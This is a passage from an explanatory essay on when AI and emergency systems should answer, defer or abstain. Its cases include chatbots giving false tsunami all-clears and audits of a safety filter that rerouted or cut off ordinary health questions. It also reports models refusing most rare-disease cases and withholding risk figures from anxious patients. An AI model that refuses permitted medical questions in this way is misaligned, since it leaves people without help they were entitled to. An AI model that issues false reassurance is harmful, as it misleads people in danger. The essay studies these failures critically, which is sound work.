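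Mount Sinai also describes a failure to defer. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show users at high risk of suicide an alert directing them to the 988 crisis line, but the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to harm themselves. Counting alerts would not have revealed this problem, because the service did show them, but often in the wrong cases.

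Another triage test found lower rates of under-triage, though its scenarios differ too much from Mount Sinai's for a direct comparison. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on patients' questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk replies from each, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Only 1.3% to 4.0% of all their replies lacked an explicit recommendation, so the chatbots nearly always gave a level of urgency.

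The replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues stopped after the model's first reply, so questions in that reply about a fever or a glucose reading went unanswered. They propose a test with scripted patient answers, which would give the model replies to use before its advice is scored.

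## What should an emergency information system do when it is unsure?

In an emergency, a correct answer can become false within minutes, a difficulty that tests on fixed medical cases leave out. During two tsunamis in 2025, AI systems failed under these conditions by giving *false all-clears*, which tell people that a danger is absent or over while it persists.

### Two false all-clears

On 29 July 2025 an earthquake off Kamchatka, in the far east of Russia, sent a tsunami across the Pacific. Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, repeatedly told users that Hawaii's tsunami warning was over. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, which carries a report by SFGate, describes one reply in which Grok claimed that the authorities had cancelled the warning at 3:23 pm because data showed no significant waves, and added "Hawaii is safe". The messages that the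 Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) sent to Hawaii's emergency managers give a very different timeline.

| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:25 pm | Earthquake off Kamchatka |
| 1:33 pm | The Center issues a watch while it investigates whether Hawaii is at risk |
| 2:43 pm | The Center issues a warning |
| 3:23 pm | Supposed cancellation, according to Grok |
| 3:51 pm | The Center continues the warning and publishes deep-ocean measurements |
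| 7:17 pm | Earliest expected arrival of the first wave |
| 8:09 pm | The sea at Kahului, on Maui, reaches 1.74 m above its normal level |
| 10:38 pm | The Center replaces the warning with an advisory |
| 8:58 am | The Center ends the advisory |

At 3:23 pm the first wave was still almost four hours away, so a lack of waves in Hawaii could not have justified a cancellation. A deep-ocean gauge had already measured a 0.9 m tsunami at 2:03 pm. Software that compared the supposed cancellation with the expected arrival time could have caught the error. The waves did no major damage, so the false replies probably harmed few people, if any, but nobody could have known that in the afternoon.

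Users also complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above its search results. One critic had added "+ai" to the search to make a summary appear, so the complaint doesn't show how often ordinary searchers saw the same error. Google's spokesperson replied that Search updates quickly and now had a dedicated alert feature for the tsunami, but this doesn't explain the earlier summaries.

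In December 2025, a Google AI summary reportedly stated that Japan had lifted all its warnings after an earthquake off Aomori, in the north of the main island. *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8* (Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, 2025) gives the official timeline. The earthquake struck at 23:15. The Japan Meteorological Agency, which issues the country's tsunami warnings, announced an advisory at 23:17, raised it to a warning at 23:23, lowered it back to an advisory at 02:45, and lifted the advisory at 06:20.

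Before 02:45, a statement that all warnings were over would have been false. Between 02:45 and 06:20, it would have been true only in the agency's narrow sense of "warning". According to 聯合新聞網's *日本規模7.7地震 北海道至福島海嘯注意報解除*, the agency uses "warning" for waves of 1 to 3 m and "advisory" for waves below 1 m. Most readers, though, would have taken the statement to mean that the danger was over. At 03:00, the Aomori prefectural government was still telling residents to keep well away from any coast under a warning or an advisory (青森県, 2025).

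Reviewed measurements from 気象庁, the Japan Meteorological Agency, show that the highest waves at Kushiro, Kiritappu and Hakodate came after the downgrade, at Hakodate as late as 05:12. None of the three exceeded 23 cm, so someone who had gone home early would probably have been safe. The agency was still right to keep the advisory in force, because it could not be sure at 02:45 that the later waves would be so small.

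### Why old and mixed reports mislead

A statement about a tsunami alert is true only for a particular earthquake, stretch of coast, alert level and period. A system that retrieves pages by topic can get any of these wrong.

An emergency information system can easily confuse two earthquakes. Ten days before the July tsunami, the Center issued a tsunami watch for Hawaii after another earthquake off Kamchatka. It cancelled the watch at 9:42 pm, less than an hour later, according to Big Island Now's *Tsunami watch issued for Hawai‘i, canceled less than an hour later* (2025). That article would have closely matched a search on 29 July for a cancelled tsunami alert in Hawaii. Nobody has shown that Grok used it, and the times don't match, so this is only a plausible explanation for the false replies.

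It also matters that people can tell where an alert applies. On the night of the Aomori earthquake, the Pacific coast of Aomori was under a warning, while Miyagi and Fukushima, further south, had only an advisory. A week later, the Japan Meteorological Agency (気象庁) announced in *津波警報等の対象地域の伝え方の改善について* (2025) that its press material would name the municipalities under each alert in 47 of its 66 forecast regions. These 47 are in prefectures with more than one forecast region, where residents might not know which alert applies to them.

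Even in one place, different parts of an emergency can end at different times. The Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *9:00 A.M., July 30, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Advisory cancelled* (2025) records an all-clear for the island's evacuation zones at 11:15 pm, although the advisory continued until the next morning. At midnight, the right answer to "Is it over?" would have been yes for a family waiting to go home but no for someone planning a swim.

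Counting sources doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because a hundred articles about a warning don't outweigh one newer bulletin that ends it. Asking the question again can expose an error only if the answers differ. It might have exposed Grok's error, since four minutes after its false reply, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were continuing.

If a system discards old messages, its designer will find the age limit hard to choose. The Center promised updates "hourly or sooner", but 89 minutes passed between its messages at 5:10 pm and 6:39 pm. A system with a one-hour limit would have discarded the first message at 6:10 pm and had no warning to show for the next 29 minutes, while the waves were approaching.

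A better rule treats "stay" and "leave" differently, because a false "stay" usually does far more harm than a false "leave". Once the system has seen an official warning, it keeps the warning in place until the issuing service ends it, regardless of news articles, social media posts or the model's own predictions. But if the system misses the cancellation, people stay away from home longer than they need to, which on a December night in Aomori could mean hours in a cold shelter. The system therefore needs a direct connection to the official messages.

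When that connection fails, the system should withhold the status and keep the instruction: "The current status of the warning is unknown. Stay away from the coast until the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center ends the alert." The Hawaii Tourism Authority did something similar in *Tsunami Update #1* (2025), issued at 9:50 pm on 29 July. It accurately reported that the waves had been smaller than the models predicted, but it didn't assume the danger had passed and still asked people to keep away from the shore until the Center gave the all-clear.

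A member of Japan's parliament reportedly proposed on 11 March 2026 that, during a disaster, search companies either show official information first or suspend their AI summaries. Showing official information first has little downside, but people may still read a false summary below it. Suspending the summaries removes correct answers as well as false ones. During a tsunami, suspension seems justified for questions about whether an alert is in force, because a national service already publishes the answer and a summary can add little. It is harder to justify for questions such as how to move a relative who uses a wheelchair, which the official page may not answer.

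### How warning services express doubt

Warning services face uncertainty in every large earthquake, and they have found ways to announce it while still giving people something to do. The Center issued its first message on 29 July, eight minutes after the earthquake. It said it was investigating whether Hawaii was under threat and gave the earliest time a wave could arrive. Emergency managers could start preparing while the Center collected more data.

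The Center had time for this delay because the earthquake was so far away. It issued the warning 78 minutes after the earthquake, more than four and a half hours before the first wave arrived. In the Aomori earthquake, the first wave reached the port of Kuji 24 minutes after the shaking. If the Japanese agency had waited 78 minutes, its warning would have come almost an hour too late for Kuji. Withholding a judgement is therefore much safer when there is time to make a better one.

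Hawaii's warning also stated that wave heights "cannot be predicted" while calling for urgent action to protect lives. The Center could tell that people should leave the shore without knowing how high the waves would be.

Japan's Meteorological Agency adopted a similar approach after a serious mistake. *長時間継続する津波に関する情報提供のあり方（報告書）図表集* (気象庁, 2024) shows that the agency issued its first tsunami warning 3 minutes after the earthquake of 11 March 2011 and an update after 28 minutes. The first warning forecast waves of 6 m in Miyagi and 3 m in Iwate and Fukushima, but the real waves were much higher. The agency's quick estimate of the magnitude had been far too low. A resident behind a five-metre sea wall could reasonably have taken "3 m" to mean that the wall would keep the water out.

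Since 2013, when an earthquake is too large for the agency to estimate its magnitude quickly and reliably, the first warnings have described the expected waves as "huge" or "high" instead of giving a height. The agency chooses the level of warning by assuming the largest earthquake it considers possible in that area. It gives heights in metres once it has a better estimate of the magnitude.

A vaguer answer can be better than a more specific one. Suppose a forecast gives a 20% chance of a wave below 3 m, 35% for 3 to 5 m, 25% for 5 to 10 m and 20% for anything higher. "Three to five metres" is the most likely of these ranges, but it would be wrong 65% of the time, compared with 20% for "more than three metres". Everyone on low ground has to leave if the wave is above 3 m, so they don't need a narrower range.

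The vaguer answer is less useful to people choosing between a nearby roof 8 m above the sea and a hill twenty minutes away, because they need to know whether the wave could reach 10 m. A vague answer is therefore safe only if the advice that comes with it suits the worst case it covers. Here, the advice would be to head for the hill if there is time to reach it.

Ending an alert raises the same problem. After the 2011 earthquake, tsunami warnings and advisories lasted about 51 hours, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *長時間継続する津波に関する情報提供のあり方(報告書)概要*, a summary of a 2024 report on long-lasting tsunamis. The report recommends that the agency word its information so that evacuees don't return to dangerous areas. The agency's meeting papers show that, in the discussions that led to the report, panel members preferred forecasts of how long high waves would continue to forecasts of when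 the agency might lift its warnings. Both could rest on the same calculation, but people who hear that a warning may end at noon will plan to go home then. If they hear instead that high waves will continue until at least noon, they know only that they must not go home earlier.

Panel members also pointed out that one message can't serve everybody. Evacuees need a simple instruction to stay where they are, while rescue teams need local detail and may accept more risk to get it. Silence is also risky, according to the same papers, because people without information may go to look at the sea. It is less clear how much this mattered in 2011, since one member doubted that a lack of live measurements was why people went home while warnings were in force.

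### An alert with blanks

Partial abstention can also help when part of a message is missing. In October 2026, Grist published a test of software from EM1, a company that makes AI tools for emergency managers. A New Mexico county had sent residents a flood alert that told them to evacuate but omitted the sender, the flood's location and who had to leave. Disaster-alert researcher Jeannette Sutton asked EM1's model to revise it.

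The new version included the county's name and instructions to go to higher ground and not to walk or drive through floodwater. It also contained three blanks: "[location]", "[evacuation area]" and "[official update source]". The original alert didn't contain these facts, and a model that guessed them could have sent people towards the flood or left them in its path. With the blanks, an official can see exactly what is missing, and the rest of the text is ready to use. This is more helpful than declining to write the alert, and much safer than writing one that looks complete but has an invented evacuation area.

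One example is weak evidence that the model does this reliably. EM1 trained it on Sutton's research, and EM1's executives are the source of the claim that it already writes better alerts than almost any human emergency manager. The revision also left out that the shelter had room for recreational vehicles, with no blank to mark the omission. None of the roughly one hundred agencies and school districts that use EM1 has yet let it automate extreme-weather alerts.

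Grist also reports a case where a chatbot guessed. After Hurricane Isaias, a meteorologist told the researcher Laura Myers that a county emergency manager in Alabama had used an AI chatbot to make a graphic of the danger to his county. The graphic showed a "sting jet" of violent wind and was meteorologically wrong, but the manager published it. A hurried official can't tell from a finished graphic which parts to check.

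The software should block any alert that still has unfilled blanks and show the official what is missing, since "People in [evacuation area]: LEAVE NOW" would be useless on a phone. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in a Michigan county, told Grist that he would let a chatbot draft an alert but would want to control when it goes out. That arrangement works only if someone is awake to fill in the blanks and send the alert.

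### When nobody sends the warning

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded in the Texas Hill Country and killed more than 100 people in Kerr County. The National Weather Service had issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 am and a flash flood emergency, its most serious alert, at 4:03 am. The county could have sent its own evacuation message to every phone in the area through the federal alert system, but did not that morning. At a state legislative hearing on 31 July, the county's emergency management coordinator testified that he had been ill and slept until about 5:30 am.

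The forecasters had recognised the danger in time, but the county did not tell people near the river to get out. A drafting tool that left every unknown detail blank would have made no difference if its draft had waited for an official who was asleep.

When an emergency system can't get the exact answer in time, it should give the most precise answer it can support. Software that leaves details for officials to fill in should therefore set a deadline. For example, if nobody has entered the evacuation area ten minutes after a flash flood emergency, the system could call a second official. If that person doesn't answer either, it could send a less specific message that the county approved in advance, such as "Flash flood emergency. If you are near the Guadalupe River, move to higher ground now." Some people would move unnecessarily, and others might be safer where they were than on a flooded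 road, so local officials have to test the wording beforehand.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

People may stop listening to a service that warns whenever it is unsure, because it will often be wrong. On 16 October 2026, Japan's automatic earthquake warning system wrongly told people across much of the country to expect strong shaking. The system had misplaced a magnitude 6.9 earthquake near Kamchatka and estimated its magnitude at 9.9 (李 and 陈, 2026, *日本气象厅就错发紧急地震预警致歉*). It predicted shaking of 7, the top of the Japanese scale, but the actual shaking reached 1 (梅林, 2026, *緊急地震速報発表→すぐ取り消し 震度7予測も、実際は震度1 アラートに困惑の声*).

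No earthquake on record has reached 9.9, so the number alone should have raised suspicion. But an absurd estimate isn't always a reason for the system to stay silent, because a real giant earthquake may also produce strange first readings. There is also very little time for checks. In the Aomori earthquake, the system issued its warning 4.1 seconds after detecting the first waves. Taking cover under a table for a minute is also little trouble for people.

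The agency cancelled the October alert after about eight minutes, using the same alert system, and apologised that afternoon. A correction sent this way can reach nearly everyone who received the error, whereas a chatbot that gives one user a false all-clear may have no way to warn that person later. Even so, 김 (2026) reports in *열도 붕괴 수준" 日 '9.9 초대형 강진' 경보에 '혼비백산'…8분만에 취소* that a rush of users after the alert stopped X from loading posts and made Yahoo's search unavailable for a time. Anyone who relied on those services to check the alert would have found nothing, which is a good reason to put the essential instruction in the alert itself.

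Research is mixed on whether false alarms change how people respond to later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false warnings, other things being equal. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that a needless evacuation for the first had little effect on whether people decided to evacuate for the second. Tornado warnings are far more frequent than hurricane evacuations, which may explain part of the difference.

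Grist's account of the 2018 mudslide in Montecito, California, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect. Residents had evacuated for a wildfire weeks before, and some didn't want to leave again. Sutton calls this "warning fatigue". But the county had also used the term "voluntary evacuation zone" and told people to be prepared to leave, when most should have left at once. The mudslide killed 23 people, and some may have stayed because evacuation sounded optional.

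Issuing fewer warnings may not protect more people, even if false alarms reduce trust. Suppose a service issues 100 flood warnings, 10 of them before real floods, and 80% of residents respond each time. Under a stricter rule, it issues only 40 warnings but misses 2 of the 10 floods. If each flood threatens the same number of people, 80% of them reach safety under the first rule. The stricter rule can match that only if every resident responds to every warning. It would spare people 58 needless evacuations, which is a real benefit, but greater trust alone would probably not make up for the missed floods.

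A service can also show how likely the danger is. In a laboratory experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015, people had to decide whether to treat roads against ice. They followed the advice less when it contained many false alarms, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. They made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing. A probability takes time to understand, so it suits a next-day flood forecast better than an alarm that goes off seconds before an earthquake.

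## When does withholding an answer cause harm?

A medical system can hurt people by giving no answer, much as a county can by sending no flood warning. In the formula for the confidence threshold, this harm is A, the cost of abstaining. A designer can't assume that A is small when any of these conditions holds:

- Delay is dangerous in itself.
- The user has no better source to turn to.
- There is a safe first step that doesn't depend on the diagnosis.
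- The system withholds answers far more often on some topics, or from some people, than on others.
- The user takes silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Asking a phone how to do CPR

CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation) means pressing hard on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped to keep some blood moving. Irreversible brain damage begins three to five minutes after circulation stops, according to *Impact of video quality when evaluating video-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, so a bystander has no time to compare sources.

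In February 2023, Murk, Goralnick and colleagues asked Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Cortana eight spoken questions each (*Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*). Only 19 of the 32 responses were related to CPR, and only 9 suggested calling the emergency services. Four gave spoken instructions. Another seven gave instructions only as text, which is hard to read while giving chest compressions. The remaining responses were irrelevant or amounted to "I don't know".

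When someone has collapsed and is unresponsive, "I don't know" is the wrong response, even though it is open about the uncertainty. Even trained dispatchers can find it hard to recognise a cardiac arrest over the phone, but a bystander should ring the emergency number whatever the cause, and an assistant can advise this however unsure it is about the rest. A dispatcher can then talk the caller through chest compressions. *Quality of dispatch‐assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers following a standard protocol* reports that this help can double the share of cases in which a bystander attempts CPR, although the compressions are often poor. Patients who get CPR from a bystander are two to four times as likely to survive, so even poor CPR is probably much better than none.

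Murk and colleagues also typed the eight questions into ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. It gave relevant information every time and instructions for six of the eight. Across all five products, 17 responses included instructions, but only 8 of those described how deep to press and only 6 how fast. ChatGPT's lead suggests that assistants built on current language models would do better, but there seems to be no published repeat of the test.

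Murk and colleagues advise calling the emergency services before asking an assistant, which is right for anyone who can call. But some areas have no dispatchers who give CPR instructions, and some bystanders don't share a language with the dispatcher, lose the connection, or fear the police or the bill. In these cases, the assistant may be the best source available.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

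Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google tried its eye-screening software there. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. This process took up to ten weeks, while the software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

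For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used a deep learning system. To protect accuracy, the designers had made the software reject any photograph below a quality threshold. They had trained it on high-quality images, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

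Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Under the old arrangement, a specialist would have looked at the photograph first, and the patient might never have needed to travel. Some people therefore missed a day's work under the faster system that they would not have missed under the slower one. Nurses resented this most when they thought the rejected image showed a healthy eye. They may sometimes have been wrong, since a dark patch in an image can hide the damage that the screening is meant to find.

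Google's team changed what happened after the software rejected an image. Beede (2020), a researcher at the company, explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, and the trial stopped referring those patients automatically. This lowers A without changing the quality threshold, so the software can be just as cautious with less harm to patients.

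In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, specialists checked every image. The study referred 31.5% of 7,651 patients, but this figure combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and unreadable images, so it doesn't show how many people travelled because of an unreadable image.

Software can also cause harm by rejecting too few images. In an Indian study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, the software accepted all but 4 of 686 eyes as readable. Human graders found 50 unreadable, and 21 of those had cataracts, which also need treatment. The software reported swelling at the centre of the retina in 11 eyes, while the human graders found it in 34. The Thai patients lost time when the software withheld too many answers, but some of the Indian patients could have lost their sight because the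 software gave answers it should have withheld.

### Which health questions does a safety filter catch?

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that detects requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is closer to refusal than to abstention because the safeguard targets dangerous content, but a needless refusal can harm a patient as much as a needless abstention. Anthropic described the safeguard as deliberately conservative and said it affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

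Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, tested how often the safeguard affected ordinary health questions. They took the first 500 questions, in alphabetical order, from a published set of 3,173 health searches and entered each one once in a new chat. Fable 5 answered 236 in full. The safeguard sent 243 (48.6%) to Opus 4.8 before any answer appeared and cut off 21 other answers partway through.

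| Questions | Sent to Opus 4.8 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 | 88.9% |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 | 79.3% |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 | 68.0% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 | 26.3% |
| Prognosis or severity, all topics | 101 of 160 | 63.1% |
| Definitions, all topics | 137 of 276 | 49.6% |
| Diagnosis or treatment, all topics | 1 of 55 | 1.8% |

The safeguard rerouted "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" but not "Does a lump mean cancer?" It also rerouted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, but not the same question about high blood pressure. It rerouted 21 of the 22 questions containing "survive" and all 10 containing "spread". The safeguard seems to react to vocabulary, since questions about tumours and pathogens share many words. The audit can't confirm this, because questions that differ in wording also differ in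 content.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, another company's model, answered about 90% of the questions that Fable 5 rerouted. It declined 95 questions in total, and Fable 5 had rerouted only 25 of those, fewer than the roughly 46 expected by chance. This hints that many of the rerouted questions were harmless, since Gemini should have declined many of them if they were plainly dangerous. The evidence is weak because the two models were probably declining for different reasons, and the researchers reached them through different interfaces. Nobody independently judged whether the rerouted questions were harmless.

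The 500 questions were chosen in alphabetical order rather than at random, so they included too many about prognosis, which the safeguard often caught, and too many about diagnosis, which it rarely caught. This bias barely affects the overall rate, which stayed between 47.5% and 48.8% when Adiniaev and colleagues reweighted the results to match the full set. The rates for single topics are much less certain. The true rate could plausibly be from 75% to 96% for cancer and from 12% to 49% for mental health.

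The comparison with Anthropic's 5% is also loose, because that figure counts sessions on all subjects, while the audit counts single health questions. The researchers also had only four days. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June after a US government directive and restored it on 1 July with an extra classifier, which it said flags harmless requests more often. The 48.6% therefore describes only the June version.

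The largest gap is that the audit didn't record what Opus 4.8 answered. It also involved no real patients, so it couldn't record what anyone did next. Rerouting may have done little harm if the older model answered well, and its exam results give some reason to think it could have. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), Opus 4.8 got 95.0% of US licensing-exam questions right, compared with 96.6% for Fable 5 on the questions Fable 5 answered.

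In that study, however, the researchers used the interface that developers use to build products, and found no sign of rerouting to another model in any of 1,945 refusals. Many of the refusals came back empty. A patient who uses an app built on this interface may get nothing unless the developer has arranged an alternative.

Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 licensing-exam questions. If it would have answered these as accurately as the rest, about 214 of the refusals withheld a correct answer. This over-abstention can't have kept much dangerous knowledge from anybody, since the other three models answered almost every question. It also did little to improve accuracy, because the questions weren't especially hard. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

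The most extreme result came from RareBench, a set of rare-disease cases, where Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 and the other models refused none. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the mention of a clinical support system from the prompt, it still refused 1,011. The refusal rate was highest, at 99.7%, in the subset dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, compared with 48.8% in a subset made up largely of adult autoimmune disease. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the subset counts add up to 1,011, so they probably describe the second run. Families facing a rare disease often have few specialists to ask, so these refusals would be particularly harmful if they also occur in products for patients. The study sent each question only once, so it doesn't show how consistent the refusals are.

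Other models rarely refuse in this way. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. GPT-4o refused 0.44%, but about 14 of its 16 refusals were in Swahili and Zulu. A low average can therefore hide a problem that affects particular groups, although this example involves few refusals and an older model. Some small models used to refuse far more often. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B declined 74% of questions and advised seeing a medical professional, although the questions came from an exam for doctors.

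### Severe conditions and anxious questions

A system can also withhold more from people because of how they ask. For *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker tested four chatbots in March 2025. They asked, in the words of a patient, what terms such as "rare" and "common" mean when describing a medical risk. They varied how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious, and counted any reply without a number as an abstention.

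| Model | Gave no number, all questions | Severe condition | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

Across the four models, a severe condition multiplied the odds of getting no number by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of calm patients got no number, about 82% of anxious patients would get none.

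Declining to give a number was arguably prudent, because when the researchers required one, the models were often badly wrong by the official scale. European guidance for medicine labels uses "rare" for side effects that occur in at most 1 person in 1,000. The models put it at 4.2% on average, or about 1 in 24. A frightened patient who believed that figure might stop taking a medicine they need.

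But the meaning of "rare" on a label doesn't depend on whether the reader is frightened. If the models were abstaining because their confidence was low, anxious wording shouldn't have changed how often they abstained. A severe condition might justify more caution, since a wrong answer does more harm, but withholding an answer can also do more harm. If both harms double, the confidence threshold stays the same. A designer who raises the threshold for severe conditions is assuming that the harm from wrong answers grows faster than the harm from withheld ones, and should have evidence for that. In this case, the models could have given a better response by quoting the official range, which is public.

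Jackson and colleagues found that the models left the number out most often when replying to worried people, and earlier research had found that patients prefer to get numbers. "Abandonment" is too strong a word for this, because the replies still contained other information. Anxious wording made replies 69% longer and slightly easier to read, but the study didn't measure whether patients found them helpful. The models are also old now.

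Some people describe being refused mental health support as something close to abandonment. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 chatbot users and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. When one user mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He had wanted a conversation and found the advice infantilising. Another user said that a refusal felt like losing a friend. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

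The best defence of these refusals comes from professionals in the same study, who generally supported sending people to human care because they considered a chatbot's replies in a crisis too unpredictable. The user who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, but he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another participant avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared for her privacy and worried that a call might bring the police to her door. Average ratings of refusal scenarios were close to neutral, at 3.64 out of 7 for users and 4.07 for professionals. Many scenarios came from complaints posted online, and the participants had volunteered, so the study can't show how common either kind of experience is.

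These accounts suggest that refusing to answer a distressed person is prudent only when the person is able to use the help offered instead. A referral to a service the person is afraid to call can leave them with no help at all, even though it may be worded almost the same as a referral to a nearby crisis centre.

### When silence looks like good news

The people Tang and colleagues interviewed knew the chatbot had refused. Silence is more likely to reassure people who don't notice that anything is missing. A phone that shows no flood alert looks the same whether there is no flood or nobody has sent the warning.

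Suppose that 1,000 people describe chest pain to a symptom checker, and 100 of them have a dangerous cause. The checker warns 70 of those 100, can't decide about 20 and finds nothing wrong with 10. Of the other 900, it finds nothing wrong with 800 and can't decide about 100. If it shows "No warning" both when it finds nothing wrong and when it can't decide, 930 people see that message, and about 3% of them are in danger. But 17% of the 120 undecided cases are in danger, compared with about 1% of those in which the checker found nothing wrong. The shared message hides this higher risk from the people in the undecided group.

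The 21 interrupted answers in the Fable 5 audit pose a similar danger. An answer about a breast lump might explain that most lumps are harmless, then stop before it lists the signs that need an urgent appointment. Adiniaev and colleagues consider these interruptions more worrying than rerouting, because the reader gets partial information without the qualification that would usually follow. An on-screen notice marked the interruption, but a reader wouldn't know which warning was missing. The audit didn't involve readers, so it can't show whether a partial answer would reassure anyone. A simple experiment could show people the full answer, the interrupted one or an open abstention, and ask how soon they would see a doctor.

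### Do people who get no answer find better care?

Defenders of withholding argue that a person who gets no answer may go to someone better qualified, which could save their life if a chatbot's confident answer would have kept them at home. This is plausible, but the benefit depends on how many people actually go.

Some of the closest evidence comes from eye screening. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a trial in Rwanda in which software found that 275 patients needed a referral. Of those who got the result at once, 51.5% attended the appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who got referral advice later, after a human had checked the images. Fast answers seem to help, but about half the patients who got an immediate result still didn't go. A later meta-analysis, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial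 intelligence-assisted care pathways*, also calls uptake of such referrals sub-optimal.

The effect on the confidence threshold can be large. Suppose, as before, that a wrong answer causes 100 units of harm, and that withholding an answer causes 5 units for someone who then finds care and 60 for someone who doesn't.

| Share who find care after getting no answer | Average harm from no answer | Confidence needed to answer |
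|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 95% |
| 90% | 10.5 | 89.5% |
| 51.5% | 31.7 | about 68% |
| 39.6% | 38.2 | about 62% |

The last two rows use the Rwandan attendance rates only as an illustration. Those patients had been told that they needed care, whereas an abstention doesn't tell people whether they do, so attendance after an abstention could well be lower. It could also be higher in a city with many walk-in clinics. People may not look for a clinician at all. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed switched to Gemini in response to ChatGPT's refusals.

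Screening studies could already have answered part of this question, because the software abstains when it can't read an image. But *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports that the studies it reviewed lacked data on unreadable images, so we don't know how many of those patients dropped out. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a study with a more useful design. Researchers in northern India advised patients with unreadable images, as well as those with signs of disease, to visit the district hospital, and telephoned them a month later to ask whether they had gone and what the doctors had found.

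A chatbot company could run a similar study. For low-risk questions where the right policy is unclear, it could randomly assign consenting users to get an answer, a plain abstention, or an abstention with a specific referral. Researchers would then ask everyone, including those who closed the app, where they went next, how long it took and how they fared. Counting clicks on a "find a doctor" link wouldn't be enough, because a click doesn't show that the user saw a doctor. For emergencies, researchers would have to use actors or simulated cases, because withholding help at random would be unethical. The defenders' argument would gain support if people who got no answer reached competent care in time and ended up healthier than those who got one.

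## What should a system offer in place of an answer?

A system that withholds an answer can ask for a missing fact, give the part of the answer it is sure of, pass the question to someone who will answer it, or simply stop. The best choice depends mainly on who has the missing information and how long the user can wait.

### Choosing between the alternatives

If some first step is safe whatever the truth is, the system should give it at once. It should then ask the user for any fact that would settle the question. If the user has no such fact but another person could settle the question in time, the system should defer to that person. If neither can, it should say what is unknown and leave the user with the safe first step.

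| Question | What is missing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "How much ibuprofen can I give my child?" | The child's weight, which the parent can find out | Ask for the weight |
| "Can I take this antibiotic with my heart tablets tonight?", typed at noon | Knowledge of a rare interaction, which a pharmacist can look up | Defer to a pharmacist who will reply by 2 pm |
| "My toddler has eaten some berries from the garden" | The name of the plant, which the parent doesn't know | Tell the parent to ring the poison centre now and keep a piece of the plant |
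| "Will this headache come back next Tuesday?" | Something nobody knows | Say so, and stop |

As with the swallowed button battery, a system should ask a question only if some likely reply would change its advice. It should defer only if an answer will arrive in time. Two hours is soon enough for a question about a tablet due tonight, but far too late for a child who is struggling to breathe.

*A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (2026) lists two further options for a medical system: retrieving similar past cases and passing the question to a stronger model. Both can take only seconds and need nothing from the user, so it makes sense to try them first when there is no emergency.

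### Do follow-up questions help?

*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* applies this kind of routing to medical images. The system requests clarification when the input is faulty and abstains when the input is sound but the case is uncertain. This is meant to save clinicians from reviewing bad answers that a better image would have prevented.

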